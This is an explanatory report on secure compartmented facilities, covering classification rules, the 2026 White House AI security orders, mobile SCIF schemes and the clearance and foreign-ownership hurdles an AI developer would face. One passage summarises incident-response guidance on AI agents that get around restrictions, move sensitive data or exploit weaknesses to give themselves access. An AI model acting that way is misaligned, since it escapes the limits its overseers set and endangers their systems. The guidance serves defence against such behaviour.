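# Secure compartmented facilities at private company sites, and what hosting one would demand of an AI developer

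## What a secure compartmented facility is and why an AI developer might want one

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"), is a room, suite or building that the US government has approved for handling its most closely held intelligence. People may read, store and discuss this material there but not elsewhere. Many SCIFs are in government buildings, but defence contractors have run them on their own premises for decades. Developers of advanced AI models now have a reason to consider one too. In June 2026 the White House ordered two programmes in which government specialists test AI models and help protect the companies that make them, and some of what the specialists learn is likely to be classified.

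### Levels and compartments

The US government sorts classified information into three levels by the harm that a leak could do. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, information is Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. A personal security clearance is the government's finding that someone can be trusted with information up to a given level. To read any particular information at that level, the holder must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know that information for their work.

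Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified intelligence that would reveal how the government obtained it, such as through an informant, a tapped line, or a satellite whose abilities an adversary has underestimated. Intelligence agencies restrict access further by dividing this material into named compartments and keeping a list of the people admitted to each. Compartments are separate from classification levels, so a document can be both Secret and compartmented, though people often talk about SCI as if it were a fourth level above Top Secret.

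A Top Secret clearance alone does not give anyone access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The person also needs a separate finding of eligibility, approval for the particular compartment, a briefing on its rules and a second nondisclosure agreement. This process is called being "read in". An engineer who has held a Top Secret clearance for twenty years while designing missile casings will normally never see an intercepted message. The government restricts access this way because an intelligence source usually stops producing once exposed, and each additional reader increases the risk of exposure.

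### A SCIF and a closed area

Classified information that belongs to no compartment is called collateral information, and most cleared companies handle only this kind. They keep it in approved safes. If the material is too bulky for a safe or staff use it all day, they may keep it in a closed area, a locked and controlled room that meets the standards of the NISPOM rule (32 CFR Part 117), which governs how cleared companies protect classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which clears and inspects most contractors, oversees these rooms.

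A closed area can hold Top Secret documents, but SCI requires a SCIF, which falls under different rules and a different approving authority. A closed area mainly keeps people out, while a SCIF must also stop outsiders from overhearing conversations and, where the risk warrants it, from picking up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off.

The difference matters for an AI developer because a finding classified Secret with no compartment attached does not require a SCIF. A cleared company with a good safe could receive it. Whether a developer needs a SCIF depends on how the agencies mark what they want to share, and the public texts leave that open.

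### Directive 705

The rule that SCI stays in SCIFs is older than the current standard for building them. Until 2005, the director of central intelligence, who ran the CIA and coordinated the other intelligence agencies, issued the rules for SCIFs in a series of directives, the last numbered 6/9. Each agency accredited its own rooms and those of its contractors. A room that satisfied one agency did not automatically satisfy another, so a contractor working for two agencies could have to meet two sets of requirements for the same room.

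On 26 May 2010, Dennis Blair, then director of national intelligence (the post that took over the coordinating role), replaced this system with Intelligence Community Directive 705. The three-page *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence [ODNI], 2010) rescinded directive 6/9, its manual and annexes, and three policy memoranda that had amended them between 2005 and 2007. Its stated aims were to protect SCI and to make the use of SCIFs efficient, consistent and "reciprocal", meaning that one agency accepts a room that another has accredited.

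The two most important provisions are that all SCI must be "processed, stored, used, or discussed" in an accredited SCIF, and that all SCIFs must meet uniform physical and technical requirements. Because the first provision covers discussion, two employees of the same company who are both read in to the same compartment may not talk about its contents in an ordinary meeting room, even with the door shut.

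Several offices share responsibility for the rules. The directive originally assigned the detailed standards to a deputy director of national intelligence. ODNI later amended it to give that job to the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the part of ODNI concerned with foreign spying. That director also keeps an inventory of all SCIFs. Builders follow the detailed requirements in a public manual, the Technical Specifications, whose version 1.5.1 dates from July 2021.

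Individual agencies apply the rules. Each agency head may accredit a SCIF, re-accredit it or withdraw its accreditation, and may delegate these powers to a single accrediting official. The agency head may also waive the uniform requirements, or delegate that power to one senior official, who must not be the accrediting official. A waiver request must be in writing and state the mission need and each deviation from the standard. Waivers can loosen the requirements or add to them, and the agency must report each one within 30 days.

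The same officials handle enforcement. DCSA's inspectors oversee a contractor's collateral material, while the agency that accredited a SCIF is responsible for what happens inside it and can close it by withdrawing its approval.

Under mutual acceptance, a SCIF accredited without a waiver must be available for reciprocal use by intelligence agencies. The directive gives a private company hoping to share a SCIF no right to use another company's or the government's. After the 2010 change, agencies could keep operating existing SCIFs under the earlier rules until the next re-accreditation.

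### Why this concerns an AI developer

Foreign intelligence services would like to steal from AI developers. The most valuable target is probably a developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. US agencies may know things about such theft that the developer does not.

One way an agency might learn of a threat to an AI developer is by watching the hackers. Suppose an agency has quietly gained access to a server used by a foreign hacking group and finds a working password for a developer's internal network. The developer needs to know only that it should change the password. But a warning specific enough to act on may also reveal to the hackers that somebody is reading their server, so the agency may classify the warning and put it in a compartment.

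The other way is to attack the developer with its consent. A government red team, a group of specialists who break into systems to find their weaknesses, may use methods that its agency also uses against foreign targets. A full account of how the team got in would then disclose those methods.

In both cases the engineers who run the affected systems need the finding most, and very few of them are likely to hold clearances. A cleared executive can travel to a government office and hear the briefing, but the access rules forbid repeating it to an uncleared engineer who has to write the fix. Those rules don't show how often this has left a weakness unrepaired at an AI company, and the White House gave no example when it set up its new programmes.

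### What the White House ordered in June 2026

The first of the two texts is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In section 3, President Trump gave several departments 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, decides which models cross that threshold. Officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

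Those two words leave wide discretion. A developer whose model the NSA has measured may get the full assessment, a summary or nothing, and the order does not specify the level of classification. It does not mention SCIFs, and section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Section 2 also provides for a second channel for security findings, a voluntary clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The order does not describe this clearinghouse as classified.

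The White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) three days later. It is mostly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI, but section 4(c) concerns the security of AI developers. In it, Trump directed the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA, working through the NSA's AI Security Center, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days (by 3 October 2026). The partnerships are meant to help secure the most advanced American AI technology, including against malicious distillation, in which an outsider trains a rival model on the original's answers.

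The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises on AI systems
- help with vetting personnel
- joint research on security that companies "cannot undertake alone"
- better physical and cyber security at data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors already receive.

All of this is optional for both companies and agencies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* describes the effort as voluntary for companies. The list opens with "may", so an agency could form a partnership that includes no intelligence sharing. The memorandum also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer cannot insist on a briefing.

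Neither text requires a developer to build a SCIF or provides funding for one. But the activities in section 4(c) are the kind that produce classified findings. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex within 90 days and for standard methods of testing AI "at appropriate classification levels". A company that wants the fullest version of such a partnership would eventually have to decide where its staff will read classified results.

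Section 3(b) could also unsettle that decision. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, including the policy that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system on which the military depends. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for several reasons, including threat-intelligence sharing. A developer in dispute with the government could therefore keep receiving intelligence, but an agency would have to renew the exception each year.

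### The undisclosed framework of August 2026

The June order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get early access. On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official implied that the framework was unclassified, but said this did not oblige anyone to "broadcast" it.

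Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended. Sources told Axios that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, based on their accounts, that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several offices would carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models.

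During the review, the models would reportedly sit in "high-security environments", with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on access by employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own employees, which would be a considerable burden on a company that uses its unreleased models in daily work. It is unclear from the accounts what makes an environment high-security, or whether the company or the government would own it. The phrase does not imply a SCIF, because the directive governs places where people handle SCI, and a company's unreleased model is not SCI merely because it is valuable.

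More than two dozen organisations of the left and right objected to the secrecy and asked for the framework's release in a letter that Semafor obtained. Representative Lori Trahan also objected, arguing that a civilian agency should oversee AI rather than the national security apparatus. That choice would presumably also affect how many of the findings are classified. A Semafor columnist was less troubled, reasoning that there was probably little to hide yet and that anything touching on offensive cyber capabilities should stay private anyway.

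The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The first release of documents ran to 132 pages. Officials had blacked out nearly all of the substance, according to the commentator Gary Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Adam Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, 2026).

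On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the fullest account of the government's list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Officials withheld it partly under the Act's first exemption, which protects only information that the government has properly classified. This is in tension with the August remark. In the accompanying letter, officials warned of "grave damage to national security", a phrase that falls between the definitions of Secret and Top Secret.

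Another 28 of the records are messages, nearly all emails, that officials sent to AI labs between June and September to identify the trusted partners for a covered model. The government claimed the first exemption for these too. If the messages were classified when officials sent them, some AI labs already had an approved way to receive classified material by the summer of 2026. But officials may have classified the contents afterwards, or claimed an exemption that does not apply. Bot Mutiny's description of the list is consistent with all three possibilities, and the site found no court ruling on the claim.

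## Three views on where a developer should receive classified findings

A developer that wants to learn what the government knows about weaknesses in its security could build a SCIF on its own site, send cleared staff to a room run by someone else, or ask officials to write their findings so that people without clearances may read them. Nobody seems to have publicly compared all three options. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for more threat intelligence without saying where their staff would read it, and advocates of shared rooms mostly have small defence suppliers in mind. Part of the case for each option therefore has to come from documents written for other purposes.

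### A room on the developer's own site

Two submissions to the White House science office come closest to a developer's request for a SCIF. In March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) recommended "classified and unclassified communication channels" between the leading AI laboratories and the intelligence agencies. It based the idea on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which operators of critical infrastructure exchange warnings about threats. It also asked the government to speed up clearances for industry staff. Anthropic argued that the theft of a single leading model could undermine the export controls on advanced chips, because the thief would get what the chips had produced without buying any.

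A week later OpenAI (2025) asked for "classified threat intelligence" about dangers that included economic espionage by China. It wanted companies to receive this through a single, voluntary "front door" to the government, overseen by the Commerce Department. OpenAI also asked the government to speed up facility clearances, which it said could take a year or longer. It gave a different reason for this request, saying that AI laboratories need the clearance to build custom models for national security agencies.

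Neither company mentioned a SCIF in its security proposals. But a classified channel has to end in a room, and if the channel carries SCI, that room must be a SCIF. The argument for putting the SCIF on the developer's premises is mostly about how engineers track down a fault.

Suppose a government red team reports that it reached a developer's model weights through a flaw in the system that issues temporary passwords to the company's own programs. An engineer who reads the report will want to know whether the flaw survives in the version the company installed last month, and whether anyone else used it in the spring. The engineer has to leave the secure room, search the company's logs and code, and return to the report with the results, perhaps ten times in a day. Each trip takes minutes if the room is two floors down. A trip to a government building across the city takes half a day, and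 the engineer has to remember the classified details in between.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly during a break-in, which can happen at any hour. A company that controls its own room can open it at two in the morning for whichever cleared staff are on call.

All of this depends on clearing the right people, since nobody may pass the report on to an uncleared colleague. A developer with a SCIF but only three cleared executives would gain very little. Anthropic's request was consistent with this, since it asked for the clearances and the channels together.

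Some researchers would go much further and run entire AI laboratories like defence sites. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" habits do not fit the security that superintelligence would demand, and that the leading laboratories are far from able to withstand a determined attack by a hostile state. The Institute for Progress has published a proposal for a national sprint to "Security Level 5", the highest of five levels that researchers at the think tank RAND defined for protecting model weights. The sprint would cover staff vetting and buildings as well as hardware and software. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) suggests SCIFs as a template for the data centres that hold the weights.

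These proposals aim to prevent theft, and working in a data centre built like a SCIF would not entitle anyone to read intelligence. They support an on-site room only indirectly. A laboratory that already vets its staff, controls entry and limits access to the weights would have less to change to host a SCIF than a company with an open-plan office and a relaxed visitor policy.

Not everyone who wants stronger security wants the whole laboratory inside a SCIF. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that putting an entire organisation in one is "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". Nevo pointed out that most laboratory work needs no direct access to a leading model's full weights, so the strictest rules would apply to small groups. This narrower proposal fits the on-site view better, because the small groups closest to the weights are also the people a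 developer would most want to clear.

### A borrowed room

One argument for borrowing a SCIF is that a developer might seldom need it. No public figure exists for how many classified findings an AI company receives in a year. If it receives four, then building a SCIF, getting it accredited and staffing it looks extravagant, whatever the exact price. An agency worried about its sources may also prefer to keep the documents in a room it already trusts.

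Borrowing a facility also reduces the company's paperwork. Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues explain in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (2026) that a company whose staff work only at government sites or in another contractor's cleared facility can hold a "non-possessing" facility clearance. Its cleared employees may see classified material, but the company may not keep any at its own address.

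Government premises are the most obvious place for a developer to receive classified findings. In 2025, OpenAI proposed that the government set up "sandbox and testing capabilities on the secure premises of federal agencies". The proposal concerned testing models rather than briefing OpenAI about its own network, but a secure building where officials test a model is also a natural place for them to explain what they found. No large developer has publicly proposed anything closer to the borrowed-room view.

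Another contractor's SCIF might be closer to the office. Using it would require a co-use agreement, in which one agency or programme arranges to use a SCIF accredited for another. The agencies responsible for the room and the information have to consent, so the two companies cannot settle this between themselves. The nearby companies most likely to have a SCIF include large technology firms, and a developer may not want a competitor to see how many of its security engineers are using the room and for how long.

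Rented space would avoid that problem. *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes legislation under which the Pentagon would try out commercial classified workspaces, "think WeWork or hotels but for cleared small businesses and universities". The pilot's purposes include making industrial security more professional and getting new AI technology into military use sooner. It is only a proposal, so a developer cannot book space through it. The workspaces are also meant for companies seeking defence contracts, which need a desk in a SCIF for months at a time, while a developer with a security finding might need one for an afternoon and then, without warning, for a week.

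### The Secure Space Network

On 3 September 2026, the Department of War (2026) announced the Secure Space Network, a more substantial scheme for lending rooms. The department plans to design, produce and deploy about 50 mobile SCIFs around the United States, along with "related information systems". The systems matter because people in a secure room without an approved computer can do little more than read paper documents and talk.

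The department's reason was that many companies with useful technology have nowhere to discuss or develop classified material. Building a permanent facility takes time and money that a new supplier may not have. "Industry has identified access to classified environments as a major barrier," said James Mismash, who directs the Pentagon's small business office and its work on industrial base growth. Officials hope more companies will move from unclassified conversations to classified development and production, and that competition among the military's suppliers will increase.

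According to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, agencies want to see a secure room before they award work involving Top Secret information or SCI, but a small firm can't justify the cost of a room until it has won the work. The largest contractors don't have this problem because they already run many permanent SCIFs. Accordingly, Harper (2026), in *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*, describes the beneficiaries as small businesses and "other innovators".

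The Pentagon's Office of Industrial Base Growth leads the scheme. It may put the units on military bases, at other "mission-relevant" places, or at APEX Accelerators, which advise businesses on selling to federal, state and local governments. The Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites, is a partner, apparently because of its experience building in small batches and improving each one. The announcement also mentions fixed facilities for longer-term work. Harper infers from its references to "surge-capable" production that the Pentagon may eventually want more than 50 units.

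Mobile SCIFs are not new. In May 2025 the manufacturer CenCore announced a $19 million award from the Pentagon and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory for secure rooms in the form of shipping containers, according to Defence Industries' *CenCore Awarded $19 Million Contract By Department Of Defense* (2025). The Secure Space Network would apply much the same idea to a business park instead of the battlefield.

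MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, noted that the department had given no timetable for the network's 50 units and few details of where they would go. Burkhart and colleagues could not tell whether companies would have to pay. A week after the launch, ClearanceJobs reported that the programme was in its initial phase. There appears to have been no public report since then of a site being chosen or a unit delivered, so a developer making plans in December 2026 should probably treat the network as something the department intends to build.

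### Whether a large AI developer could use the network

A developer with no defence contract could not use one of these rooms just by asking. Burkhart and colleagues stress that the network provides space but does not make any company eligible for classified information. The NISPOM rule bars a contractor and all its employees from access until the government has found the company itself eligible. To start that process, the company needs a formal sponsor, either a government agency or a cleared prime contractor. DCSA then examines how the company is organised, who its key managers are and whether foreign interests have influence over it.

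The lighter, non-possessing clearance would be enough, since the developer would store no classified material at its own office. The developer would still need a sponsor, and a company without defence work has no customer who would naturally act as one. An agency that wanted a partnership with the developer under the June memorandum might sponsor it, if the agency could show that the company needed access.

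Even then, the developer would be an unusual user of the network, which the department set up so that suppliers could "compete for classified defense work". Reading a warning about one's own servers is not work for the military, and the department has not published rules on whether a company could use the network for that. With perhaps one unit per state on average, the nearest might also be no closer than the nearest federal building. An agency willing to sponsor a developer will usually have SCIFs of its own, and it would be simpler to meet there. The network looks more useful to a small AI company that already supplies the military than to a very large one that does not.

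Some of the largest developers, however, have experience with defence work. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI describes a contract to deploy its models in classified settings. Anthropic calls itself the first frontier developer to deploy models on the government's classified networks. Such work must involve at least some cleared people, but it does not establish that either company runs a SCIF.

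Anthropic's case also shows how easily a developer could lose access to a borrowed room. After talks over the military's use of its models in classified settings broke down, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation usually reserved for foreign adversaries. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the two sides were still fighting in court in May, while government agencies were testing Anthropic's Mythos model. A developer in that position might be shut out of the Pentagon's rooms but still admitted to another agency's. Owning a SCIF would only partly protect it, because the agency that accredited the room can withdraw its approval.

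### Findings that uncleared staff can act on

OpenAI's later *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) called for "faster, more actionable sharing" between government and industry, but did not ask for classified rooms or quicker clearances. OpenAI wanted to know who the attackers are, which servers and tools they use, how they work, whom they target and how they get around a model's safeguards. It proposed connecting to the channels the government already uses for cyber defence, with a real-time hub where AI companies and cloud providers could exchange warnings.

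OpenAI did not withdraw its 2025 request, and some of the government's existing channels for sharing intelligence are presumably classified, so calling the plan a change of mind would overstate it. But its reasoning favours wide distribution. The company wrote that "attackers will not wait" and argued for equipping trusted defenders at every level instead of a very small number of approved partners.

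That argument is strong for AI developers because the people who repair a weakness are often not the people who would get clearances, and some of them don't work for the company. If intruders are getting in through a flaw in a widely used open-source library, the volunteers who maintain the library have to fix it, and other developers have to install the fix. A SCIF at one company's headquarters doesn't help them, but an unclassified warning that anyone may forward could reach them all the same day.

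Citizenship limits and slow government hiring add to the case. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examines a related problem, how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis, and finds the clearance system badly suited to it. Such work will often require clearances open only to US citizens. Even the faster government hiring routes routinely take three to six months, which the institute considers far too slow for a crisis. A developer clearing its own engineers would avoid the hiring process but face the same limits on who can hold a clearance.

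Wide distribution is also fairer to smaller companies. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) raises the concern that the government's voluntary testing framework could favour the largest developers, which already have security teams. A channel that works only for companies with cleared staff and an accredited room would favour them further.

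The government already does something like this for the space industry. Since March 2025, the Space Force's Space Systems Command has sent unclassified threat updates to more than 900 commercial providers through a programme called Orbital Watch. The updates cover cyber intrusions and interference with satellites in orbit. Much of what the military knows about threats to satellites must come from sensitive sources, so this is decent evidence that officials can write useful warnings without exposing those sources, or are at least willing to try. The number of recipients does not measure how many fixed anything as a result.

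The most likely provider for AI developers is the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the agency that works with companies. Through the Center, the NSA (2026) offers free cybersecurity resources to contractors in the defence industrial base. A developer without a defence contract may not qualify, even if it has the necessary clearances. The White House's June memorandum could help, because it allows agencies to offer AI companies similar support.

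The Center also houses a Super Intelligence Security Center, which seems to be the AI Security Center of the June memorandum under a new name. On 20 October 2026 the Security Center, the government's standards institute NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which anyone can download. The guidance sets out ten practices to help organisations prepare for, detect, contain, report and recover from what the agencies call control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend. The agent might get around restrictions to reach a forbidden network, move sensitive data to the wrong place, or find and exploit a weakness to give itself access.

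One encouraging thing about the guidance as a model for sharing findings is that several agencies agreed on a text about a new and delicate problem and published it for everyone who needs it. Some of it may also help against spies, since a company that can notice an AI agent copying sensitive files is more likely to notice a person doing so. But the agencies wrote about models that misbehave during tests, not about foreign services that steal weights. The practices are also the same for every reader, so a developer can't learn from them that someone has broken into its own systems.

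The main reply to the unclassified view is that when officials remove everything that might expose a source, they may also remove what the defender needs. In the earlier example of a password found on a hacking group's server, the safest public advice is to change passwords regularly and require a second proof of identity, which any competent security team already knows. The team needs to know which account the password belongs to, and when and from which machine the group got it, because the answers would show whether the group has taken anything else.

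Officials can often find something in between. They might send the company a releasable extract, which agencies call a tear line, telling it to reset every account on one system by Friday without giving a reason. An engineer can act on that, but the company fixes the symptom without learning the cause. If the password leaked from an infected laptop, the group will soon have the new one too.

A classified briefing helps the engineers understand the problem better before they change anything. Holding it in a SCIF doesn't remove the risk to the agency's source, because wherever the engineers read the warning, the hackers may notice that their password has stopped working.

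### Where the views part

The three views differ on five points. For most of them, the answer depends on nonpublic facts about the particular developer and its agencies.

- Whether the right people can qualify. Only unclassified findings avoid the need to clear both the company and its engineers. AI Frontiers cites an estimate, based on where researchers took their first degrees, that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China. That figure covers AI researchers in general and not the staff who run a company's servers, so it may overstate the problem for a security team. If the engineers who matter are mostly US citizens, an on-site room becomes much more attractive.

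- How cost and delay compare with the useful life of a finding. AI developers rebuild their systems constantly, and a report on software that the company has since replaced is mostly of historical interest. A long wait for a room therefore counts against building one in response to a single warning. It counts for less if the developer expects findings to keep coming for years.

- What can leave the room. If officials will let a simple instruction out, one cleared person can read the finding in a borrowed room and tell the engineers what to change. If even the instruction is too sensitive to release, a room on site won't help much either, because nobody outside it could make the repair. The on-site room has its clearest advantage between these extremes, when the engineers need many hours with the finding to work out a repair that they can then discuss openly.

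- How much daily work would change. One small room for a few people is a modest burden. Running a whole laboratory on defence lines is a different proposal, and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go and work for a startup. Even a small room takes some of the best security engineers away from their screens, however, and possibly at the worst moment.

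- Whether the weights become any safer. A SCIF protects the intelligence inside it, while the weights stay on servers elsewhere. Anthropic asked for new security standards for those servers separately from its request for classified channels. The measures that OpenAI says it is taking, such as tighter limits on who can reach sensitive systems and closer monitoring of insiders, need no accredited room at all. An advocate of the on-site SCIF has to show that classified findings would lead to repairs that such measures would miss.

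## Whether an AI developer can qualify: sponsor, company clearance, foreign ownership and staff

An engineer at an AI company can normally read a classified finding only after the government has approved both the engineer and the company. This applies even in a borrowed SCIF, so a developer that decides against building its own still faces most of the legal work.

### Finding a sponsor

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance under the federal NISPOM rule (eCFR, *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*). An agency or cleared contractor may sponsor the company at any stage of a contract or agreement that requires access to classified information, including bidding.

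The sponsor has to show a need. According to Cooley GO's guide for start-ups, *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, DCSA will consider a company only if it has won, or in some cases is pursuing, government work that requires access. The usual evidence is a DD Form 254, the contract security classification specification, in which the agency sets out the clearance level and security requirements for the work.

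An AI developer that only wants to hear about vulnerabilities in its own network has no such work to cite. It may still qualify, because Section 117.9 covers agreements as well as contracts and requires a "legitimate" government need. Keeping American model weights away from foreign spies could plausibly be one. But the section on individual employees, also in the eCFR, is narrower, requiring a contractor to determine that an employee's access is essential to work on a classified contract. A willing agency would probably be safer writing a small contract, perhaps for a joint red-team exercise, and attaching a DD Form 254. No agency appears to have said publicly whether it would sponsor a developer based on a partnership alone.

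The agency could also request a limited clearance, which covers a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement or circumstance. The agency would have to describe a compelling need, explain why the clearance should be limited and formally accept the risk. A limited clearance could suit a developer that expects one set of findings from one agency, but it would be awkward for one that receives findings from several, because DCSA confirms the clearance only to the agency that requested it and withdraws it when the need ends.

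Developers that already sell to the military have more potential sponsors. Anthropic's Claude models reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and cloud services (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). A cleared partner like these could sponsor a developer. It could also do much of the classified work itself, so the use of a developer's models on a classified network is weak evidence that the developer holds a facility clearance.

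DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 application packages a year and was returning 67% of them as incomplete in December 2025, according to Jones in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment site for cleared workers. DCSA told applicants it could not provide a timeline. A developer's lawyers can reduce the risk of a returned package, but they depend on the sponsor to get its part right.

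### The officers a company must have

DCSA clears a company partly by clearing the people who run it. The eCFR text requires three officers, each with a personal clearance at the same level as the company's:

- The senior management official, normally the chief executive, who is accountable for the cleared site and cannot delegate that accountability.
- The facility security officer, who supervises day-to-day protection of classified information.
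- The insider threat programme senior official, who runs the company's programme for spotting employees who might leak or steal.

One person may hold more than one of these posts. A company that processes classified information on its own computers must also appoint an information system security manager. All these officials must be US citizens except in exceptional circumstances.

The rule requires the chief executive to make decisions "based on classified threat reporting". The head of a cleared company is evidently meant to read intelligence about threats, which is close to what AI developers have asked for. But the rule was written with defence contractors in mind, and this duty does not oblige any agency to send a report.

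DCSA also looks at everyone else with real influence over the company, including majority shareholders and anyone with direct or indirect authority over its management. It can require these people to get clearances or let the board formally exclude them. To exclude someone, the board must affirm that the person will not have access to classified information and is not in a position to harm the company's classified work. A foreign co-founder with a board seat might therefore not disqualify the company. A chief executive who could not get a clearance would be a much bigger problem, since the company cannot permanently exclude its senior management official.

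A large American developer would easily meet some of the remaining conditions. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity in its business dealings. DCSA must also find that the company does not pose "an unacceptable risk" to national security. DCSA is a Pentagon agency, so that judgement would matter a good deal to a developer in a dispute with the Pentagon.

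### Foreign ownership, control or influence

Under the test in the eCFR, DCSA must then decide whether a foreign interest can direct or decide matters affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorised access to classified information or harm a classified contract. DCSA also counts power that a foreign government could use in future, so it considers an investor's veto even if the investor has never used it.

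The rule sets no ownership percentage at which this power begins. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, says a foreign stake of 5% or more can require remedies, and that rights such as a veto over board decisions can require stronger ones. DCSA considers the size of the stake, the investor's country and its record of espionage against the United States, any government ownership, the sensitivity of the information, and the company's record of obeying technology transfer rules.

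The company starts by filling in Standard Form 328, which asks about foreign shareholders and other foreign ties. Question 11 covers agreements with foreign persons. In March 2026, Jane Dinkel, an industry member of the committee that advises the government on industrial security, complained that the question was so broad that companies spent months gathering details of irrelevant commercial arrangements (Information Security Oversight Office, *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report*, 2026). An AI developer with business customers in dozens of countries would probably have an unusually long answer.

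Under a companion rule in the eCFR, if DCSA finds that a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence, the company is ineligible until it has put remedies in place. The remedy depends mainly on how much power the foreign investor has.

| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board identifies the investor and its shares, and certifies every year that the investor has no access to classified information |
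| Has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Owns or controls the company and keeps a direct voice in running it | Special security agreement | The investor may not have a majority on the board, and the company needs further approval for SCI |
| Owns or controls the company but gives up its votes | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens approved by the government vote the shares independently |

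DCSA can combine these remedies and add others for foreign influence that does not come from share ownership. It might ask a company to change a loan agreement, reduce its dependence on foreign income or separate the unit that does classified work from the rest of the company.

The further approval in the third row is called a national interest determination. The government must decide that it is consistent with the national interest to give SCI to a company that is still under foreign control, even with the safeguards of a special security agreement. DCSA makes the determination, but for SCI it must first ask ODNI to agree. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the system, explained that officials work on the determination alongside the facility clearance. But for SCI, the company must wait for ODNI even if everything else is ready.

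Some companies with owners in closely allied countries do not need the determination. According to the preamble to the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), Congress removed the requirement for certain companies in the National Technology and Industrial Base, a legal grouping of American and allied industry. The grouping includes Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but not Japan, Singapore or the Gulf states.

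### OpenAI and Anthropic under the test

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading independent developers, both have large foreign investors. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, said at the end of 2025 that it held about 11% of OpenAI. Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, among the investors in its September 2025 funding round. Shareholdings at both companies have probably changed since then, and neither has published a Standard Form 328, so any conclusion about how DCSA would treat them is an inference.

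OpenAI's position resembles an example in DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, in which a British national owns 10% of a company's voting stock but cannot appoint a director. The suggested remedy is a board resolution. If SoftBank has no right to a board seat and no special veto, a resolution might be enough for OpenAI. If SoftBank does have a right to a seat, OpenAI would probably need a security control agreement. Neither remedy limits access to SCI.

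Besides owning shares in OpenAI, SoftBank is a lead partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. DCSA looks at contracts and debts as well as voting rights. A company that depends on a foreign investor to finance its buildings could have trouble showing that the investor has no influence over its operations, even if the investor has no seat on the board.

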